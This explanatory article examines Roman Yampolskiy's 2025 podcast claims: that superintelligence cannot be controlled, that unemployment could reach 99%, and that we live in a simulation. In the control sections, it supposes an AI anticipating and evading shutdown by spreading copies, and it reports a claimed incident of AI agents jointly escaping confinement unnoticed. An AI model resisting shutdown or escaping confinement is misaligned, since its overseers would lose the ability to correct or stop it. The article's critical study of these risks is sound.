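# Roman Yampolskiy's 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO: job loss, uncontrollable AI and the simulation hypothesis

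## Before the interview: Yampolskiy and his case that superintelligence cannot be controlled

On 4 September 2025 the podcast The Diary of a CEO released a ninety-minute interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy told the host, Steven Bartlett, that AI could bring 99% unemployment within five years, that people cannot control a superintelligence, and that we almost certainly live in a simulation. He had been making the claim about control the longest, and had published nearly all of his argument for it before the recording.

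### The guest, the programme and the terms

Yampolskiy's background is in computer security. The podcast The Great Simplification (2026) introduces him as the founding director of Louisville's Cybersecurity Lab, with more than 100 publications. He says he came to AI safety from poker bots, programs that play online poker against people, and from wondering what would happen as the bots kept improving.

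Bartlett is an entrepreneur and an investor on the BBC programme Dragons' Den. His podcast has more than 13 million YouTube subscribers and 60 million listens and views a month, according to *Steven Bartlett*, an undated World Economic Forum profile. The figures may have been a little lower in September 2025.

The official description of The Diary Of A CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010. The subject is older. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote a sceptical post about "Friendly AI" in 2006, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long chapter on it in 2008. Yampolskiy cites both. Whether he was the first to use the term "AI safety" is harder to settle, because the description names no publication in which he did so.

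Yampolskiy repeatedly refers to three kinds of AI. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as chess or protein folding. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. Superintelligence, as he uses the word, is a system smarter than all humans in all domains. Control means people's lasting ability to determine what an AI system does, including as it improves itself.

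Yampolskiy told Bartlett that for about five years he had believed safe AI was achievable. A year later he told The Great Simplification that it had taken him "almost a decade" to give up the idea. The longer figure fits his publications better, since his general paper on uncontrollability dates from 2020, but the two figures may also refer to different moments, his first doubts and his final conviction. His method was to take each tool that control would require and try to show that nobody can have it.

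*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Yampolskiy, 2023), an essay written with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, summarizes the case. It argues that to control a system, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. If none of these is possible for a superintelligence, people cannot control it. The title of Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, which he was promoting when he appeared in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), reflects this argument.

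### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) criticized researchers for putting so much effort into the control problem without first asking whether it can be solved. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and distinguished four types of control. He illustrated them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

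- Under explicit control the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it applies some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order and stops at the gym, because by its own reckoning the passenger would benefit from a workout.

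Yampolskiy's thesis is that none of the four can guarantee both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox in which a person orders the machine to "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has carried out the order, so no behaviour satisfies the command. He modelled this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute.

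The logic is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence, as Yampolskiy himself has pointed out. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey he wrote with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb, lists the result as proven only "under degenerate conditions". It adds that the result covers only explicit control and holds equally for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's control over themselves. Armies still function even though a sergeant cannot make a private comply with the order "Disobey!"

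His argument against delegated control has more substance. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy answers that those improved people are not us. If the AI acts on the wishes of a version of humanity millions of steps removed from today's, that later version is in charge, and it may want things that today's humanity would find appalling. He compares us to babies, who may be very well looked after but are not in control. This is a stronger argument against control than against safety, and he concedes in the same paper that losing control need not mean catastrophe.

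Yampolskiy covers the remaining two types, implicit and aligned control, in a single paragraph, treating them as compromises that trade safety for control or the reverse. This is the thinnest part of the paper, but it is where the argument most needs to be strong because, as he notes, aligning AI with human values is the approach researchers pursue most. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy leave the status of implicit, aligned and delegated control open for further research.

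He tries to close the gap with results from other fields, including Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that does its job as well as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the survey points out that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that a good enough one may not need such a model. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house comfortable while modelling almost nothing about the house.

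### Predicting something smarter

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. That is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The usual objection is that an amateur playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the next move but can predict the winner with great confidence. Yampolskiy grants this. He writes that the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would play on any given turn, only that they would try to win. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought people could forecast a superintelligence's behavior in fair detail from its creators' values, and the physicist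 Michael Nielsen, who thought the laws of physics would at least rule out some possibilities.

He replies that knowing the goal does not make the method safe. There are many ways to reach any outcome, and most have side effects nobody wants. This hardly matters in chess, where the worst a move can do is lose a game. In the 2026 interview, he said that a tester can check that a flight-booking program does not put the departure after the arrival date, but that nobody can list what to check in a system that does original physics.

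That is a good reply, but it changes the question. People need to know whether they can keep a system's actions within tolerable bounds, and the proof does not address that. Brcic and Yampolskiy rightly ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which also argues against building superintelligence, gives a more mundane explanation for unpredictability. It says the training data contains the results of many different tasks, so a system has to learn those tasks to predict the data well. If that is the cause, the problem comes from present methods and could change with them.

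### Programs that nobody can check

Verification raises a similar difficulty. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. Safety is such a property, so no universal safety test can exist.

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but an engineer can write a particular program so that its behaviour can be proved. Yampolskiy gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify line by line. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the task would be hopeless if the machine had arrived from outer space, but that we are designing it ourselves.

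Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but responds with an estimate based on conference attendance. About 10,000 people attend a top machine learning conference, and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first AGI at about 1%. If they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, it would rise to about 9%, leaving a 91% chance of facing what is in effect an arbitrary program. The arithmetic is right, but workshop attendance is weak evidence about who will build AGI, and even a careless laboratory does not pick its program at random.

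Yampolskiy has a better answer in the way developers now make AI. They train a large neural network instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the result, as he described it in 2026, is a huge matrix of numbers. A researcher may find one cell that responds to faces and still not know how the network reaches a decision. Russell's way out is therefore open only to people who build systems they can analyse. People can sometimes check a system's output without understanding the system. For example, a proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical proof regardless of who or what found it, but nobody has a comparable checker for the claim that a new technology will do no harm.

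### One error in a billion decisions

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy describes the task as building the most complex software ever, on the first try, with "zero bugs" for a hundred years or more. He sets such a severe standard because there is no second attempt after an existential disaster, whereas someone whose password is stolen can get a new one.

A small calculation shows why this worries him. If each decision goes wrong with probability *p*, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to 1 − e^(−*np*). If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of at least one error is about 63% after a billion decisions and about 95% after three billion. At almost any fixed error rate, a system that makes decisions quickly enough will soon be likely to make an error.

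However, the result depends on its assumptions. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. For a given average rate, clustered errors make an error-free run more likely but a bad episode worse. The error rate may also change. If the risk of disaster were 1% in the first year and halved each year after, the total risk over all future time would never exceed 2%. Most errors are also not disasters. If a separate safeguard caught 999 of every 1,000 errors, the chance that one gets through in the first billion decisions would fall from 63% to about 0.1%.

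Yampolskiy would dispute each of these reasons for optimism. He expects the risk to grow as systems become more capable, because every improvement brings new ways to fail, and he does not expect human-designed safeguards to contain a system smarter than humans. These fears are reasonable, but they are predictions about how AI will develop, and the arithmetic does not prove them.

Much therefore depends on what he means by "impossible". The 2020 paper starts by saying that 100% safety is out of reach and that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", but its conclusion says of a controllable superintelligence that "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". The arguments support the first claim much better than the second. The 2021 survey says that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, asks how strong a guarantee would be enough, and likens the problem to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous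 stake outweighs a small probability.

His answer is that safety cannot be partial where extinction is possible, and in the essay with Hunt he calls merely probabilistic confidence unacceptable. People can share this judgement about how much risk to accept without believing in any impossibility theorem. When Geoff Nielson of Info-Tech Research Group asked why his estimated probability of doom was below 100%, Yampolskiy said that one of his proofs might contain a mistake.

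### What Bartlett's audience heard

Yampolskiy and Bartlett spent little time on any of the theorems. Yampolskiy compared the safety rules that companies put on their models to a staff manual, which lists forbidden conduct but doesn't stop clever employees from finding ways to misbehave. The comparison fits rules that developers add to a finished system. It applies less well to attempts to shape a system's goals, which the 2020 paper treats separately as "motivational control".

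Bartlett then asked why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI. Yampolskiy called the idea silly and invited him to try switching off a computer virus or Bitcoin, both of which run on many machines at once. He added that a superintelligence would also have foreseen the attempt. In 2023, he and Hunt had likewise argued that unplugging would fail because the AI would exist in multiple copies in the cloud.

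The analogy assumes that the system has already spread. Bitcoin survives because thousands of people want to run it on their own computers, whereas the largest AI models need specialised data centres with known owners and power supplies. While a model stays there, its operators can turn it off. Yampolskiy responded in 2026 that a system might already be dangerous during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would notice in time, which a comparison with Bitcoin cannot settle.

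Yampolskiy wants companies to build only narrow AI. In the 2020 paper he reasons that a narrow system has a finite set of choices, so people can in principle find and fix every mistake, while a general system can fail in infinitely many ways. But a finite set can still be too large to check. Chess has a finite number of positions, and nobody will ever examine them all. His own examples of unpredictable machines are also narrow ones. Narrow AI is probably safer mainly because it can do less. It is also unclear whether companies could keep to narrow AI. In the same paper he quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, who doubts that "just build tools, not agents" is tenable.

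Yampolskiy also challenged the laboratories to publish a peer-reviewed paper explaining how they will control superintelligence. The demand is fair, since these companies say they are building it. Their silence is good evidence that they have no such method now, but weaker evidence that none can exist. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued, in a passage that Yampolskiy himself quotes, that early failure to solve a problem is little evidence of its difficulty unless it produces a proof of impossibility.

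As a cautionary example, Yampolskiy told Bartlett about OpenAI's superalignment team, which had promised a solution within four years and which, he said, the company cancelled about half a year later. His outline is accurate, but the interval was about ten months. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, pledging it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders had left. Yampolskiy and Hunt had predicted failure at the outset, because the company never asked whether the problem was solvable in principle. But the team closed with more than three years of its schedule left, so its closure is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether the problem can be solved.

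### The control question in 2026

By 1 September 2026, when he recorded The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy had hardened his position. He compared controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and called for a permanent ban, saying a pause would not be enough. Perpetual motion would violate conservation of energy, a law physicists have tested for well over a century. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because no law of similar standing rules out controlling superintelligence.

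The host, Nate Hagens, raised a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Yampolskiy, thousands of AI agents worked together for four months to escape their confinement, and nobody noticed for months. He took this as confirmation of his warning, in a 2012 paper, that confinement would fail. An incident like that is troubling because it shows that present safeguards are inadequate, but it cannot show that all possible safeguards would fail.

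Asked how colleagues receive his argument, Yampolskiy described two reactions. Some tell him it is obvious, because no software is ever perfectly safe. Others accept the difficulty but expect to use AI to help make AI safe, which had also been the superalignment team's plan. His answer to the second group, which dates from 2020, is that a controller must be at least as smart as the thing it controls, so building a controlled superintelligence would require already having one. This argument works against a single leap to superintelligence but is less convincing against a series of small steps, in which people use a system they already trust to help check a slightly stronger one. Nobody has yet shown whether that approach would work. When he told Hagens that there is "no really counterargument so far", he left out the objections in his own survey.

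Yampolskiy reported that some AI laboratory leaders had suggested they might be open to pausing, and that perhaps 1,200 employees had signed a letter asking the government for the means to slow down. He thinks each company carries on because its rivals would replace it if it stopped alone, so he wants the United States and China to press them all at once. Those open to a pause do not necessarily agree with him that control is impossible, since someone who thinks the problem is solvable but unsolved would also have reason to want more time. When Hagens asked whether the companies might be building controls that outsiders do not know about, Yampolskiy said it would be wonderful if they had worked it out, but he did not think they knew how.

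## The interview, 4 September 2025: the forecast that nearly all jobs could go

Yampolskiy's forecast about jobs does not depend on his argument about control. An AI that obeyed every order would threaten employment as much as a disobedient one, and perhaps more, since employers would be more willing to use it. He made the forecast about ten minutes into the conversation, when Bartlett began going through a list of dates. He came back to it several times.

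### The steps of the forecast

Yampolskiy expected AGI by 2027, a date he credited to prediction markets and the heads of the leading AI labs. In Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, a machine-made transcript, he then speaks of "a drop-in" that provides "free labor, physical and cognitive". The software seems to have missed a word after "drop-in", probably "employee". He reasoned that if a $20 subscription or a free model can do what an employee does, it makes no sense to hire people for most jobs. He expected computer work to go first. He said humanoid robots were "maybe 5 years behind", so in five years machines could do all the physical work too. He predicted 99% unemployment, compared with a 10% rate that he called "scary".

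In Yampolskiy's forecast, the only jobs left are those that buyers want a human to do. He imagined a rich person, such as Warren Buffett, keeping a human accountant out of habit, and compared this to paying extra for goods made by hand in America. He called such preferences "almost a fetish" and thought the market for them was tiny. Asked later about 2030, he said humanoid robots would probably compete with people in every domain, including plumbing.

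Bartlett asked whether the argument applied to his own job. Yampolskiy answered that a language model could read all his books, train on every past episode, and learn which questions bring in viewers. He may be right about the preparation, but many people watch the programme for Bartlett himself, which puts his job among those Yampolskiy had just exempted from his forecast.

### Whether the 99% is a forecast of unemployment

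Yampolskiy qualified the figure almost at once: "It doesn't mean it will be automated in practice." He said video phones existed in the 1970s, but nobody had them until the iPhone. People might therefore have "a lot more time with jobs", but the capability to replace most workers would come very quickly.

The forecast's date is also imprecise. Five years from the interview is 2030, but if computer work is automated when AGI arrives in 2027 and robots are five years behind, the date is 2032. Yampolskiy's answer about plumbers supports 2030, though it implies that robots are only three years behind.

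More than an hour later he said, "we can replace 60% of jobs today with existing models". He added that 99% of the economic potential of current technology was still unused, and that the economy could grow on it for decades without superintelligence. Bartlett asked whether unemployment would therefore rise gradually over the next 20 years. "I think so," Yampolskiy replied. He also said "we have AGI", which makes it unclear what he expected to arrive in 2027.

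These remarks are about four different quantities:

| Quantity | What Yampolskiy said about it |
|---|---|
| Work that AI could do | 60% of jobs now; nearly all of them once robots are good enough |
| Work that AI would do more cheaply | Most jobs, if a $20 subscription replaces an employee |
| Work that employers have given to AI | Very little, with 99% of the economic potential unused |
| People without jobs | 99% in five years, but also a gradual rise over 20 years |

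The gaps between them can be wide. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that human labour would remain cheaper for decades in jobs computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. There was also a wide gap between the 60% of jobs Yampolskiy thought AI could replace and the US unemployment rate at the time, which was just over 4%.

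He described the 99% as "unemployment", and a few minutes later he complained that governments have no programmes for a rate that high. But if the rate reaches 99% in 2030, it can hardly rise over the following 15 years. His statements would be consistent if the 99% meant the share of jobs that machines could do. AI and robots would then be capable of nearly every job by about 2030, but unemployment would climb slowly because employers would take decades to hand the work over.

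Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligence would speed up its own adoption, since he expects one almost immediately after AGI, but then video phones are the wrong comparison. He also claimed that about half of all jobs do not need doing. If so, employers already pay millions of people they could do without, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they will drop their staff as soon as a cheap subscription can replace them.

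### The forecast in jobs per month

Official figures show what the literal claim would require in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary Table A. Household data, seasonally adjusted* (2025), the labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, was 170.8 million people in August 2025. Of these, 163.4 million had jobs and 7.4 million did not, a rate of 4.3%. If the labour force stayed the same size, 99% unemployment would leave 1.7 million people in work. Over the 60 months to September 2030, the net loss would have to be

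(163.4 million − 1.7 million) ÷ 60 ≈ 2.7 million jobs a month.

The worst month of 2020 was April, during the first pandemic closures. The bureau's report for that month, *The Employment Situation* (2020), shows that employment fell by 22.4 million and unemployment reached 14.7%, the highest rate in a series that began in 1948. That fall in employment is about eight times the monthly loss in the forecast. The March 2020 fall of about 3.0 million is closer. The forecast, taken literally, would require losses close to March's every month for five years, with no recovery. Yampolskiy was also talking about jobs that would not come back, whereas 18.1 million of the 23.1 million people unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff.

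If the deadline were 2032, about 1.9 million jobs would be lost each month. Over 20 years, the loss would be about 670,000 a month, which is still like a severe recession lasting the whole period. Assuming an even pace makes the forecast look more plausible, because a slow start would mean steeper losses later.

The unemployment rate is an awkward measure for such a world because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In April 2020, 9.9 million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, and far more might stop looking if machines did nearly everything. The share of all adults with a job, which avoids this problem, was 59.6% in August 2025 and would be about 0.6% under the forecast.

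### A tool or a worker

Bartlett raised the usual objection that the Industrial Revolution created careers nobody had imagined. Yampolskiy replied that earlier inventions were tools. Fire and the wheel changed the world, he said, but a wheel cannot invent anything. A tool might let two workers do the work of ten, and the other eight would find new jobs. He argued that AI is itself a worker, so an employer can give it the new jobs too.

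For the same reason, he could not recommend any retraining. He said people once told artists to learn to code, then told coders to become prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI, until AI became better at that too. He expected the current trend, designing AI agents, to last a year or two.

Some economic theory supports this. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into elementary tasks and argue that new occupations only recombine them. They too use prompt engineering as an example. It involves deciding what one wants, writing a request and judging the answer, all of which people did long before generative AI. If machines could do every elementary task, they could also do the work of any new occupation.

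Mechanical telephone switching shows what happened when a tool replaced workers. Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Later cohorts of young women were still as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because they became typists, secretaries or food service workers, and much of the secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. But ten years after a changeover, the people who had been operators at the time were less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

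This is the pattern Yampolskiy describes for tools. A mechanical switch could connect a call but could not type a letter, so people were still needed to type. Cases like this, in which the machine could not do the replacement job, therefore cannot refute him. But in this argument he assumes that AI will be able to do every such job, and he gives no reason to expect this by 2030.

### If machines did everything better and more cheaply

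Even if it does happen, some economists would still expect people to have work, because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because it gives her more time to operate. Similarly, while computing power is scarce, people could do the work that would use the most of it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, examines this idea with a model in which the amount done of each kind of work is

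X = L + Q/α

Here L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that computing power keeps growing while the supply of human skill does not. If an essential task were reserved for people, the economy would soon run short of it, so AI ends up doing all the essential tasks, sometimes alongside people. Human work keeps some value because each unit of labour saves α units of computing, but nobody can earn more per unit than the cost of that computing.

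If Yampolskiy's $20 monthly subscription really did everything an employee does in 160 hours, nobody could charge more than 12.5 cents an hour for the same work. Goods would presumably become much cheaper too, and Restrepo measures wages by what they buy. He concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could otherwise withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that the proof fails if such a zone must compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Thompson and colleagues, who start from an economy that is already partly automated, doubt that workers would gain. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so a job paying 12.5 cents would be illegal. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that human work would still be worth something, but not that employers would pay a living wage for it.

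Another objection relies on bottlenecks. If production needs many tasks and machines cannot do all of them, the people who do the rest become more valuable. For example, the economist Michael Webb explains in 80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* that cash machines reduced the staff each bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to open, so banks opened more, and total branch employment rose.

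The economists Korinek and Suh show that wages depend on whether such tasks run out. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity, because automation eventually covers them all. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, which are also Yampolskiy's two horizons, and wages collapse in both cases. Nobody in their model is unemployed, however, because they assume that people supply all their labour at whatever wage it fetches. Even a complete collapse in the value of labour might therefore lower pay before it raised the unemployment rate.

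Once machines can do everything, there are no bottlenecks left for people to fill. Restrepo suggests people could still do "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without and which may never be worth the computing power to automate. He wrote only that much human work "may never be automated", though Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most of it won't be. People would keep the supplementary jobs because they did them for less than the computing would cost, so they would lose those jobs too if AI were cheaper at everything.

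Demand for human service holds up better, because improving a machine doesn't make it a person. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs" that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist over a tireless system as skilled as the best therapists in the world.

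Yampolskiy's 1% is a guess about these tastes, and it looks low. Leisure and hospitality alone employed about 16 million Americans before April 2020, judging by that month's job losses. If customers wanted people in half of those jobs, they would employ nearly 5% of today's labour force. But unemployment would still be about 95%. Human service would have to become a far larger part of the economy to prevent mass unemployment, and a preference for human waiters would not make it grow that much.

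Slow adoption is the best objection to the date. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces the automatic telephone switch from its invention in 1889 to AT&T's first dial telephones in 1919 and the replacement of its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. AT&T had capital, scale and its own equipment factory, but it was slow partly because operators were tied into nearly everything else it did, including billing and pricing, and partly because automatic switching was not profitable in small towns. Webb adds that electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual users, and that doctors' and lawyers' professional bodies are good at resisting change.

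Some technologies have spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross mention antibiotics and hybrid corn, which required few changes from the people who used them. This is why the "drop-in" employee matters so much to Yampolskiy's forecast. An AI that used the same software and answered the same emails as the person it replaced would avoid much of the reorganisation that delayed AT&T, and copying it would be cheap. Robots can't be copied this way, because somebody has to build each one, so a very fast loss of office jobs is easier to believe than 99% unemployment by 2030. But if machines were better and cheaper at everything, slow adoption would only delay the losses.

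### Income and meaning

Yampolskiy told Bartlett that the economic side "seems easy", because free labour would create abundance and society could then provide for everyone. He worried more about how people would fill another 60 or 80 hours a week, and what mass idleness would do to things like crime and pregnancy rates. He said people who hate their jobs would be happy, but many others get their sense of meaning from work.

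He passes too quickly over income. Abundance makes it possible to support everyone, but in Restrepo's model labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all of it goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing, either of which would need political support. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme inequality could give shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. That would make such support harder to win, at a time when workers could no longer bargain by withholding their labour.

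Restrepo largely agrees with Yampolskiy on meaning. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them after AGI. Thompson and colleagues are a little more hopeful that people would still want to work. They suggest that as basic needs become easier to meet, people may seek out work for the chance to learn or create, and that having a machine do it for them would defeat the purpose.

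## The interview, 4 September 2025: the remarks on living in a simulation

Yampolskiy's claim that we live in a simulation starts from the same technology as his jobs forecast, AI as capable as a person. About 56 minutes into the interview, he told Bartlett that if human-level AI and lifelike virtual reality are both possible, somebody can combine them to make artificial worlds with people inside. He promised to run a billion simulations of the interview once this was cheap. There would then be one original and a billion copies, so, he argued, anyone hearing him was probably in a copy. He said he was "very close to certainty" that we live in a simulation.

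He added in passing that his argument assumes simulated people have experiences. The episode's audio title used the word "proof", but he offered an argument that depends on this premise, among others.

Yampolskiy also made this argument in *Hacking the Simulation* (2022), where he wrote that if people commit now to running enough simulations of the current year, they can raise the probability that they are in one towards 100%. He cites a 2010 essay by Paul Almond on whether people can "retroactively" put themselves in a simulation. But the paper is about how to escape from a simulation, and it says at the start that it does not evaluate the evidence for being in one, as does the abstract of the journal version, *How to Escape From the Simulation*. His near-certainty therefore has to depend on the argument he gave Bartlett.

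Yampolskiy's promise could not change whether Bartlett was already in a simulation. At most it is fairly weak evidence that somebody will run the simulations, since people often fail to do what they promise. Taken literally, the promise also covers only the people in the studio. Simulating the interview requires two minds and a room, so somebody who heard the episode a week later would be in a simulation only if Yampolskiy had simulated listeners too.

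### Bostrom's three possibilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considered "ancestor-simulations", in which an advanced civilisation recreates the mental lives of its forebears. He calculated the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations as

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

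Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N_I is the average number those interested civilisations run. The 1 stands for the original history.

Suppose that one civilisation in a thousand reaches this stage and runs a billion simulations. That is an average of a million simulations per civilisation, so 99.9999% of people live in simulations. The share falls to half if only one civilisation in a billion does this. Bostrom therefore concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

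Yampolskiy asserted the third option, whereas Bostrom recommended in 2003 dividing one's belief roughly evenly among all three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number. He says many people who find one of the three options obvious are overconfident.

Other estimates of the chance that we live in a simulation vary widely. Harris reports in *The simulation argument reconsidered* that the philosopher David Chalmers puts it at roughly 25%. Yampolskiy's paper gives Elon Musk's estimate as more than 99.9999999%, but according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026), Musk's estimate is now 50%.

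### What the billion adds

Let p be the probability that somebody runs N simulations of our situation with conscious people in them. If it happens, N of the N + 1 versions are simulations. If it doesn't, none are. The chance of being in one is therefore

p × N ÷ (N + 1)

When N is a billion, this is almost exactly p. Ninety-nine simulations would give 99% of p, and the rest of the billion add only the remaining 1%. If p is 10%, the answer is about 10%, and promising more simulations can't raise it above that. So Yampolskiy can be nearly certain that he lives in a simulation only if he is nearly certain that the simulations will happen.

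This is consistent with Bostrom's formula, in which it was enough for one civilisation in a thousand to run simulations. If many civilisations exist and a few run simulations, those few can produce most of the people. But if computers cannot be conscious, no civilisation can produce a simulated person, and a large N does not reduce our doubt about whether computers can be conscious.

Yampolskiy's promise depends on at least four conditions. The technology must become cheap, people must survive to use it, somebody must run the simulations, and the simulated people must be conscious. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 66%. For the combined chance to reach 99%, each condition would need a chance of about 99.75%.

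The condition of survival is a particular problem for Yampolskiy, because if he is right about superintelligence, he may not live to keep his promise. His paper suggests that our simulators are probably AIs, and that we might be a by-product of their attempts to understand human preferences. In that case the simulation hypothesis could still hold, but p would depend on what a superintelligence chooses to do, which he has argued nobody can predict.

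The astronomer David Kipping worked out what happens if we have no idea whether anyone runs such simulations. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, merged Bostrom's first two possibilities into one hypothesis, that nobody runs them, and gave it the same prior probability as the alternative. The probability of living in the original world is then

1/2 + 1 ÷ (2(N + 1))

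so the probability of living in a simulation is always just under one half. This is the earlier formula with p set at 50%. Kipping calls one half the most generous figure anyone can assign, but that is only so for people who accept his even split. Someone who followed Bostrom and gave each of the three possibilities a third would get about 33%, and someone with good reason to think p was 90% would get 90%. Kipping's calculation is useful mainly because it shows where the number comes from.

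Kipping also finds that if humanity began running such simulations, the odds that we are in one would rise sharply, because that would rule out the hypothesis that nobody runs them. Bostrom agrees. But this requires actual simulations, and Yampolskiy has so far only promised to run them.

The billion would matter if, as some philosophers hold, a theory becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. By that rule the chance of being in a simulation is pN ÷ (pN + 1), and with N at a billion, even a p of 1% gives 99.99999%. But the same rule would require people to be nearly certain of almost any theory that implied enough observers, however poor the other evidence for it. Bostrom's argument relies on a much weaker principle, which people can use to guess which observer they are but not to decide which theory of the world is true.

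Kipping discusses an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll that starts from the fact that simulated worlds have less computing power than the world that runs them. If simulations contain further simulations, most worlds will be at the bottom level, where nobody has enough computing power to simulate a conscious being. So if Yampolskiy is right that we live in a simulation, we are probably at that level, and he couldn't keep his promise.

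Bostrom answers a related worry, that people in a simulation could not trust what they know about computers. If we are in a simulation, he says, the third possibility is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the original argument works. This is a good defence of the claim that one of the three possibilities is true, but it does not show which one.

### Which one are you?

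Even if most people live in simulations, concluding that you probably do requires a further step. Birch points out in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism* that Bostrom's argument for this step is independent of his argument for the three possibilities. Bostrom relies on what he calls a bland indifference principle: if a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are should be x. He compares this to carrying a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you do.

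The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) that the principle cannot hold for every property. He imagines a rational woman, Rat, who knows that more than 90% of people like her are simulated. She also stubbed her toe last night while listening to bootlegs, watching baseball and drinking vodka in a rocking chair, and she is very confident that no other human has had quite that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Since almost nobody has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and sumans make up more than 85% of the total. If Rat applies the principle to both properties, she must be more than 90% confident she is simulated and more than 85% confident she is a suman. Both can be true only if she never had the experience, so she must be at least 75% confident that she didn't, even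 though she knows she did.

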